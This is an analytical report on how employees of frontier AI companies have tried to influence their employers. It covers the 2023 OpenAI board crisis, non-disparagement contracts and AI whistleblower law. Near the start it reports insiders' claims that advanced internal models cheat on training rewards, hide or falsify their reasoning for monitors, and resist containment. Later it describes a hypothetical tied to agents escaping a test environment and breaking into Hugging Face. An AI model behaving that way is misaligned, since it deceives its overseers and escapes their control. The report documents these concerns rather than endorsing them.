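Mills gave an unusually detailed account of such objections on 24 November 2026. Mills's sources described arguments over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI far more powerful than the public ones. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in tests.

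The sources gave technical reasons for their concern. More capable models are better at finding ways to earn training rewards by cheating. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. These disagreements weaken the employees' position, because a researcher who wants better monitoring may refuse to sign a demand to stop training, and one who wants training to stop may see better monitoring as an excuse to continue. Managers can then choose the mildest proposal and truthfully say that they listened to staff.

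A company that kept a model internal would lose sales, but this might do little to slow the race, because the company could still use the model to build the next one. Outsiders would also have less chance to study it. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Both companies also said they might slow down, but neither committed to it.

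The most concrete evidence of a sacrifice was Anthropic's statement that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Competitors can take advantage of such a delay, so it is a better sign of caution than a promise to consider holding back. But Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted or whether employees had asked for it. Security staff may have persuaded managers to delay, or managers may have decided on their own that they could not protect the model from theft.

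Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared these executives would choose profits over safety. That fits the New York Times report about dismissed warnings at OpenAI. But people who lose an internal argument have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who win one, so press reports probably make internal objections look less effective than they are.

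### Cheap requests and expensive ones

Employees have had more success with requests that cost their companies little.

| Request | Cost to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End Google's Maven contract (2018) | Small | Google let the contract expire |
| Never build technology for war (2018) | Small at first, much larger later | Google made a narrower pledge and dropped it in 2025 |
| Keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control (2025) | Moderate | OpenAI agreed after talks with two attorneys general |
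| Refuse the Pentagon's demands together (2026) | Large | OpenAI and later Google made their own deals |
| Support tools for pacing AI (2026) | Almost nothing yet | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request at once |
| Stop training new frontier models (2026) | Very large | Neither company had agreed by late November |

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than cost. The OpenAI restructuring suggests that employees can win a more expensive concession when an official has the power to block their employer's plans. Military contracts also divide employees, because many people at these companies want to help their country's armed forces, and safety testing may not divide them in the same way.

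Employees also consider what they can get when choosing their requests. *Pacing the Frontier* was worded so that executives could sign it, which makes its success weak evidence of how the companies would have answered a harder demand. A better test would be a moderately demanding request with wide support among the people who train models, such as a fixed minimum period of testing before any release. Managers could realistically grant it, but it would put them at some disadvantage whenever a competitor was close behind.

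The table also shows why the date of a judgement matters. In 2019 Google's weapons pledge looked like a lasting victory, and it may have kept the company out of some military work for several years. The endorsements of July 2026 also required almost no sacrifice from the companies when they made them. They will require a real one only if governments build the tools and ask a company to slow down when it would rather not. Employees could then remind their executives of what they had signed, but Google's employees also had a published promise to point to, and the pledge still did not last.

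## The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis: which side employees took

The most forceful threat that employees of a frontier AI company have made was in support of their chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and on Tuesday night the company announced his return.

Much of the evidence about that week comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the charitable mission of the organisation they founded together. The case made directors and executives testify under oath and hand over private messages. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the latest exhibits are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026 and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live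 updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### The board's power and its reasons

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote its directors out. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people in every area, benefits humanity. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Neither the staff nor Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a vote on dismissing the chief executive.

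The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

Senior employees had prompted the dismissal. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner testified that it began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which reproduces parts of his sworn testimony from October 2025, shows that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati,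 the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had to wait until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left the board in quick succession. In Hirschman's terms, two of OpenAI's most senior technical people had used voice, and their audience, unusually, had the legal authority to act.

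### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday and immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few other researchers.

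Microsoft learned of the decision from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity.

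The directors were meanwhile discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. Toner more cautiously called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to The Verge's running notes on the trial (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

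By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. The staff letter became public on Monday.

On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should join a new board. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. Altman returned that night as chief executive under a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only previous director to keep his seat.

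### What the staff signed

The signers first praised OpenAI's models, safety work and products, then told the directors that their conduct had "jeopardized all of this work". Their threat to quit was slightly less definite than the headlines suggested. In the copy of the letter printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, which had jobs for all of them. The next sentence was firmer: "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". They also wanted two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the reinstatement of Altman and Brockman.

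Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 on Monday, and Silicon Republic found 599 on a published copy. By Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) gives a later total of more than 750. There seems to be no definitive final list, but these figures suggest that 94% to 97% of employees signed.

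The employees got most of what they asked for. Three of the four directors left, Taylor became chair, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs. But D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation and came back without a board seat.

### Why almost everyone signed

Money may have been one reason employees supported Altman. In October 2023, the press reported that OpenAI was arranging a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares that winter could have lost the whole sum if the company collapsed. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner cited the tender offer as one reason some people wanted Altman back, along with affection for their team and fear of losing their jobs. The sale went ahead early in 2024.

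The timing fits this explanation, but it fits the others equally well, because Altman's return protected the shares, the jobs and the team. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth, but by May 2026 he held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares. A better test would be whether recent hires, who had few shares to sell, were slower to sign than long-serving staff, but no public data show whether they were.

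There is also good evidence of loyalty. The employees Scott described were promising to resign before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job, so they weren't simply taking a better offer. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman's return. But many also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which expresses attachment to colleagues at least as much as to Altman.

Signing did not necessarily mean trusting Altman, either. Murati, the first to sign, had written him a list of complaints about his management in September 2022, and she testified that he had undermined her and had not always told the truth. Sutskever, who had written the memo against him, signed too.

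The board's failure to explain itself gave employees another reason to oppose it. Signers complained that it had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation of them. Altman said the directors refused to tell him what he had been less than candid about, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). Toner acknowledged that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side before acting.

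Yet the board did have written evidence, in a memo that Sutskever had compiled mostly from material Murati had given him. Both of them signed a letter complaining that the board had produced none. Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source. It would also have been open to attack, because Sutskever testified that he had relied on her for several allegations and had not checked them with the other people involved.

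Murati and Toner blame each other for the silence. Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). But at about 2.30 on Monday morning she had texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Both statements can be true if she heard the directors' reasons and found them inadequate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She complains that Murati never told her own team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in its decision.

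The letter also blamed the board for replacing Murati after two days. Toner testified that Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Neither woman is a neutral witness, but the texts support Toner on how much Murati knew about the board's reasons, which was far more than the other signatories did.

Pressure from colleagues is harder to document, since people seldom say they signed for fear of standing out. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", though she had not heard the calls herself. Toner said in her podcast interview that some employees feared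 Altman would retaliate against anyone who opposed him.

In Granovetter's threshold model, the last hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought than the first hundred. Someone deciding on Monday evening could see that most of the company had already signed, including the executives who would set their pay if Altman returned.

Altman knew about the letter in advance. In his overnight messages with Murati, he asked whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". On Monday morning she called it "our petition" in a message to Scott. These exchanges don't prove that Altman organised the letter, and hundreds of people had their own reasons for signing. But most of the senior management was on the same side as the staff, so the letter was not purely a protest by ordinary employees against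 management.

Of the motives for signing, fear that the company would collapse has the strongest support in sworn testimony. Murati said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he signed to try to keep it from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

This fear could also be self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. An engineer who thought the board was right but expected 700 colleagues to leave would face staying at a company with no team and shares worth very little. The engineer's best hope would be for Altman to come back quickly, so signing would make sense even for someone who would have voted to dismiss him. That could explain why support was nearly unanimous even though opinions about Altman differed, at least among the people who worked most closely with him.

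The testimony comes almost entirely from executives and directors, who can say little about why a junior engineer signed. Most likely, the board's silence left the staff as a whole with no argument for accepting the dismissal, and the prospect of the company's collapse gave them an urgent reason to reverse it. Money and loyalty were also reasons to want it reversed.

### Did the staff choose against safety?

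Defenders of the staff argue that nobody had given employees a safety reason for Altman's removal. The board's statement mentioned only candour. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. After taking over, Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Later evidence partly supports them. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

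But OpenAI published only that summary. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk, testified that she was most concerned that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Some of the directors' complaints involved safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also didn't tell the directors about a trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India before the committee signed off on it. Toner and McCauley found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to a court filing, Altman responded that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release.

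A board that exists to keep a dangerous technology safe has to rely on what the chief executive tells it. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" when the stakes for safety were about to rise. On this view, a lack of candour was a safety problem even if no model had harmed anyone.

Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. This is the most specific allegation, but it is weaker than it sounds. Schizer told the jury that no board should accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyers could prove it. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo based on what Murati told him. In his deposition, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through a safety review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had since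 learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The staff's defenders are therefore largely right about what employees knew. Employees did not knowingly choose profit over safety. Even Jan Leike, who left over safety six months later, publicly called for the board to resign, so he evidently did not think in November 2023 that keeping the directors was the safer option.

But the signers also chose not to wait to find out. Three days after the dismissal, they demanded that every director resign, when they could have asked for the evidence or for an independent investigation while Altman stayed away. Employees who cared mainly about oversight would probably have tried to keep some of the directors, whatever they thought of the board's behavior that weekend.

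The new board also had less experience of AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that this concerned her. Nadella told the court that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He thought the directors needed the maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

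### Why the directors gave way

With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and after Sutskever changed sides the other three could still have outvoted him. The handover also relied on the board's legal power. Taylor later pointed out in court that the outgoing board technically appointed its own successors.

At first, Toner seemed ready to let the company fail. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, she replied that it would be consistent. The signers quoted her remark as proof that the directors were unfit. The remark had some basis in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says that the organisation's primary duty is to humanity and commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first.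 Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was "definitely" not one of them.

Microsoft's offer made that position much harder to hold. If OpenAI's staff had scattered, the most advanced AI project would at least have slowed down, but by moving together to Microsoft they could continue the same work under the same leader, at a company with shareholders and no nonprofit board above it. The directors would have kept control of an organisation with almost no staff. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

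She also said the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", while Nadella testified that he made it because employees were already planning to leave. Both accounts fit the dates. People were threatening to resign by Friday night, but leaving for an unknown start-up would normally have cost them their unvested shares. On Tuesday, Scott publicly promised OpenAI's staff that Microsoft would match their pay if they joined, so for a few days they could quit with almost none of the usual financial penalty for leaving an AI company.

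Microsoft's $25 billion estimate is about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, including those who had no part in training models. This is what Microsoft was prepared to spend to hire them, not what OpenAI would have lost, but it shows how much a competent team was worth if it could be moved intact. Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for these people to go to Microsoft's competitors. On Monday Murati had asked him for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

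The episode therefore shows that the staff of a frontier company can overturn a decision as important as firing the CEO in less than a week. It is much weaker evidence of what they could win for safety, because their demand did not hurt the business and had the support of the executives and the largest investor. If the same 700 people had threatened to leave unless OpenAI stopped training new models for six months, Altman would not have been discussing when to send their letter, and Microsoft would have had little reason to spend $25 billion on a team that refused to build what it wanted. Without an employer willing to hire them all, many of them might not have signed.

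### Boards that can dismiss a chief executive but cannot keep the staff

The board could have avoided some of what went wrong in November 2023. Sutskever called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and told the court that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". The directors gave their chosen successor less than a day's notice and did not make sure that she would defend the decision. They had not prepared a statement of reasons that employees could judge for themselves, had no plan for the tender offer, and didn't know what Microsoft would do.

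A better-prepared board would still have faced a dilemma. Telling more people in advance might have won their support, but each extra person made a leak more likely, and Sutskever feared Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them. A board can ease this problem by preparing before it considers dismissing anyone. It could talk regularly to senior researchers without the chief executive present, and agree in advance on who would take over in an emergency. It could also promise that employees' share sales would go ahead whoever was in charge. Such a promise might have mattered a great deal in 2023, when staff had reason to think the board's decision would cost them money.

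Because a rich partner can offer to hire everyone, a board with a safety mission also needs terms with its main investor, such as a commitment not to recruit staff as a group during a leadership dispute. An investor that has spent billions of dollars is unlikely to agree to this, and courts may not enforce it, particularly in California, where the law strongly protects employees' freedom to change jobs. So a board may have to rely on persuading enough of the essential staff to stay, which means the few dozen of the 770 employees who can keep training and running the models.

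Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate the industry. The events at OpenAI support their first point, although a board that had explained itself might have done better. An outside regulator would have one clear advantage over the directors, because a company's employees can't dissolve a regulator by threatening to work somewhere else. They could still make enforcement painful by moving to another country or to a company the regulator does not cover.

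Taylor (2023) announced at the end of November 2023 that he would step away once the transition was complete, but he was still chair when he testified in May 2026. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The board had essentially the same power in 2023, and that power does not oblige researchers to stay.

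## Are employees free to warn the public?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI told him he could keep his vested equity only if he signed a promise never to criticise the company, and he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million. By his own account, it was at least 85% of his family's wealth.

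### How OpenAI's exit contract worked

Under OpenAI's contract, people could lose pay they had already earned as well as their unvested shares. Employees held units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's future profits. The documents governing the units required anyone who left to sign a release within 60 days or lose their units. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and barred people from revealing that the agreement existed.

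Former employees who signed still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because they could sell their units only through tender offers, and the company decided who could take part.

The secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a former employee who said nothing about safety had no complaints or was keeping quiet to protect $2 million.

Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities. Sam Altman said the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained those powers and had his signature. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the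 same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and in June the company reportedly agreed to treat current and former employees equally in tender offers.

This is one of the clearest cases of insiders changing a frontier company's behaviour. OpenAI had used these terms for years and dropped them within a week of the first report, so it is hard to believe it would have dropped them otherwise. But the change cost OpenAI little money, because the units already belonged to the people who had earned them, and keeping the terms would have made it harder to recruit anyone who had read about them.

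### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company.

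The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

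The fourth is the most demanding. The signers accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, but said that until one existed, they should remain free to go to the public.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Mostly met just before the letter | Mostly met in 2024 | No specific public promise known |
| Anonymous channel that reaches outside experts | Partly met by a hotline | Partly met by an internal channel | No specific public promise known |
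| Freedom to raise concerns publicly | Disputed since October 2026 | Met in some prominent cases | No specific public promise known |
| No retaliation for disclosing confidential information as a last resort | Not met | Not met | Not met |

When the letter appeared, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its past agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. Its responsible scaling policy later that year included a similar promise and a way for staff to report violations of it anonymously. Neither company gave an independent organisation the role the signers wanted. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report misconduct, but Google did not write it with AI risk in mind.

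The evidence for Anthropic's record on the third demand is that two senior researchers agreed with parts of Jacob Coxon's public warning and stayed in their jobs. That is encouraging, but both were prominent, and punishing them would have embarrassed Anthropic.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the signers pointed out that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, a company may break no law by training a model it cannot reliably control.

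The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only for government employees. Private-sector workers rely on separate statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws also require a legal violation, although Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's does not.

Since 2016, federal law has protected people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

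Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting warnings about danger, as the American proposals mostly do, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that existing protections apply, as the European Union does.

### The rules and proposals

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The main protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion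 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover many more people. Current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the United States could report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger from AI. They could tell a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress.

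But the bill protects a warning about danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, write that this condition has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues work for or with groups that campaign for stronger protections, but their reading of the bill is persuasive on this point.

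Congress had not passed the bill by July 2026, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November 2026, lawmakers were pushing to add chip export controls to the bill, so its text was probably not yet final (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). There is no confirmation that negotiators kept the whistleblower amendment.

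Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to get comments before formally introducing it, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft, Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. However, it also protects any disclosure that the law for government employees would cover, which seems to bring in the "substantial and specific" standard. A court would have to decide whether that cross-reference works for private employees.

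The draft would also make more conduct illegal. For example, a developer could not knowingly make inaccurate statements about catastrophic risk in the report it must publish with each new model. An employee who knew that such a report was false would have a violation to report. Members of the public could confidentially report serious incidents to a federal office, but the office would be required to review only developers' reports.

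The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also block, for three years, state rules that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A company could argue that these include SB 53's whistleblower protections. Employees might then have an ambiguous federal standard instead of an explicit state one.

The sponsors later introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and risk assessments, but it is unclear whether the bill kept the draft's whistleblower protections. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A month later, one sponsor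 was still asking for a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with protection from August 2026. The directive covers reports of lawbreaking, including breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

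The directive also protects some people who go public. They must normally report the problem to the authorities first and wait for a response, but they can skip this step if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or that the authorities would not handle it properly. An engineer in California could report to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European law to get an American job back.

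| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Covers a danger that breaks no other law? | Protects going public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if it could be catastrophic | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Yes, if the company responded badly | No |
| Defence bill amendment | Fate unclear | Much the same as the bill | Apparently not |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably | No |
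| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | In force | Often, because failing to manage serious risk can be a breach | Yes, on conditions |

Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, but the American measures protect warnings to managers and officials, so none of them would clearly have protected him in doing so. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure of unclassified information when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This would bring the American bill close to the European rule.

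### An employee who sees a failure coming

Sayidali and colleagues apply the law to a hypothetical engineer who foresaw the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She maintains the computers used for testing and notices that agents could get out through a software flaw. She tells her manager, who adds an alarm but keeps to the schedule. She then writes to a senator's office, and the company fires her.

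Without a law written for AI, she would struggle to win. Breaking into another company's servers is a crime, but no break-in had happened when she wrote, and her managers did not intend one.

SB 53 might not help her either. She maintains computers and may not count as someone responsible for managing safety risks. She would also need good reason to believe that the flaw could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. She could argue that escaped agents with advanced hacking skills might cause that much harm, but a company's lawyers would reply that the attack on Hugging Face seems to have done far less.

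She would do better under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because she told a member of Congress about a particular flaw and its possible consequences. But the company would argue that the alarm was an appropriate response. She would then have to show that it was inadequate, probably using technical records the company holds. She would not have to prove the alarm inadequate under the Great American AI Act draft, but she would depend on the uncertain cross-reference.

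If she worked in Europe, she could argue that running the test without fixing the flaw was a failure to reduce a serious risk. She could also go to a journalist if she reasonably thought the danger was imminent.

Protection may also come too late to affect the decision she was worried about. The draft would require her to complain to the Labor Department and give it 180 days before she could go to court, and the test would be over by then. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting a court keep an employee in her job during the case if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated.

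### Complaining together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, so it excludes many senior researchers who manage a team.

The Act helps most when a safety problem is also a workplace problem. If ten engineers jointly complain that staff shortages leave them supervising dangerous agents through the night, they are complaining about their own working conditions. They have a much weaker claim to protection if they write that the model could harm the public.

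The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1953, when it allowed a North Carolina television station to fire technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute, the technicians had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. A group of AI researchers who publicly criticised their employer's product would face the same risk.

Labour law also limits exit contracts. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers could not even offer ordinary employees severance agreements with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that broadly waived their rights under the National Labor Relations Act. The board reverses its positions as presidents replace its members, so employees cannot rely on that ruling as they could on a statute.

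### What whistleblowers risk

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator responsible for policing such fraud.

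Employees who blew the whistle usually suffered for it. In 82% of the cases that named the employees, they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

Financial rewards made a difference. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap is large, and the researchers found little evidence that hopes of a better reputation motivated employees.

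These cases are an imperfect comparison for AI because they involved alleged lawbreaking that eventually came to light. The study leaves out warnings that managers quietly acted on, which probably ended better for the employee, and warnings that everybody ignored. AI researchers can also find new jobs more easily than most people who expose fraud. But a reward paid as a share of penalties offers nothing to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

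AI company employees also have more to lose by speaking out. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who wins a case would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages, but the bill does not say whether back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who receives half of it in shares would lose about $557,000 during a year out of work. If a court counted only the cash half, double back pay would replace that amount but provide nothing for shares that would have vested later or risen in value.

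Foreign employees who speak out may risk their right to live in the United States. Many work on visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, and the bill does not protect their immigration status. Gitau and colleagues suggest allowing them to stay and work while a complaint is pending.

It is also difficult to prove why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied discriminating. Under the bill, an employee in this position would have to show only that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal. California law goes further and presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90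 days of certain protected complaints, although the employer can rebut that presumption.

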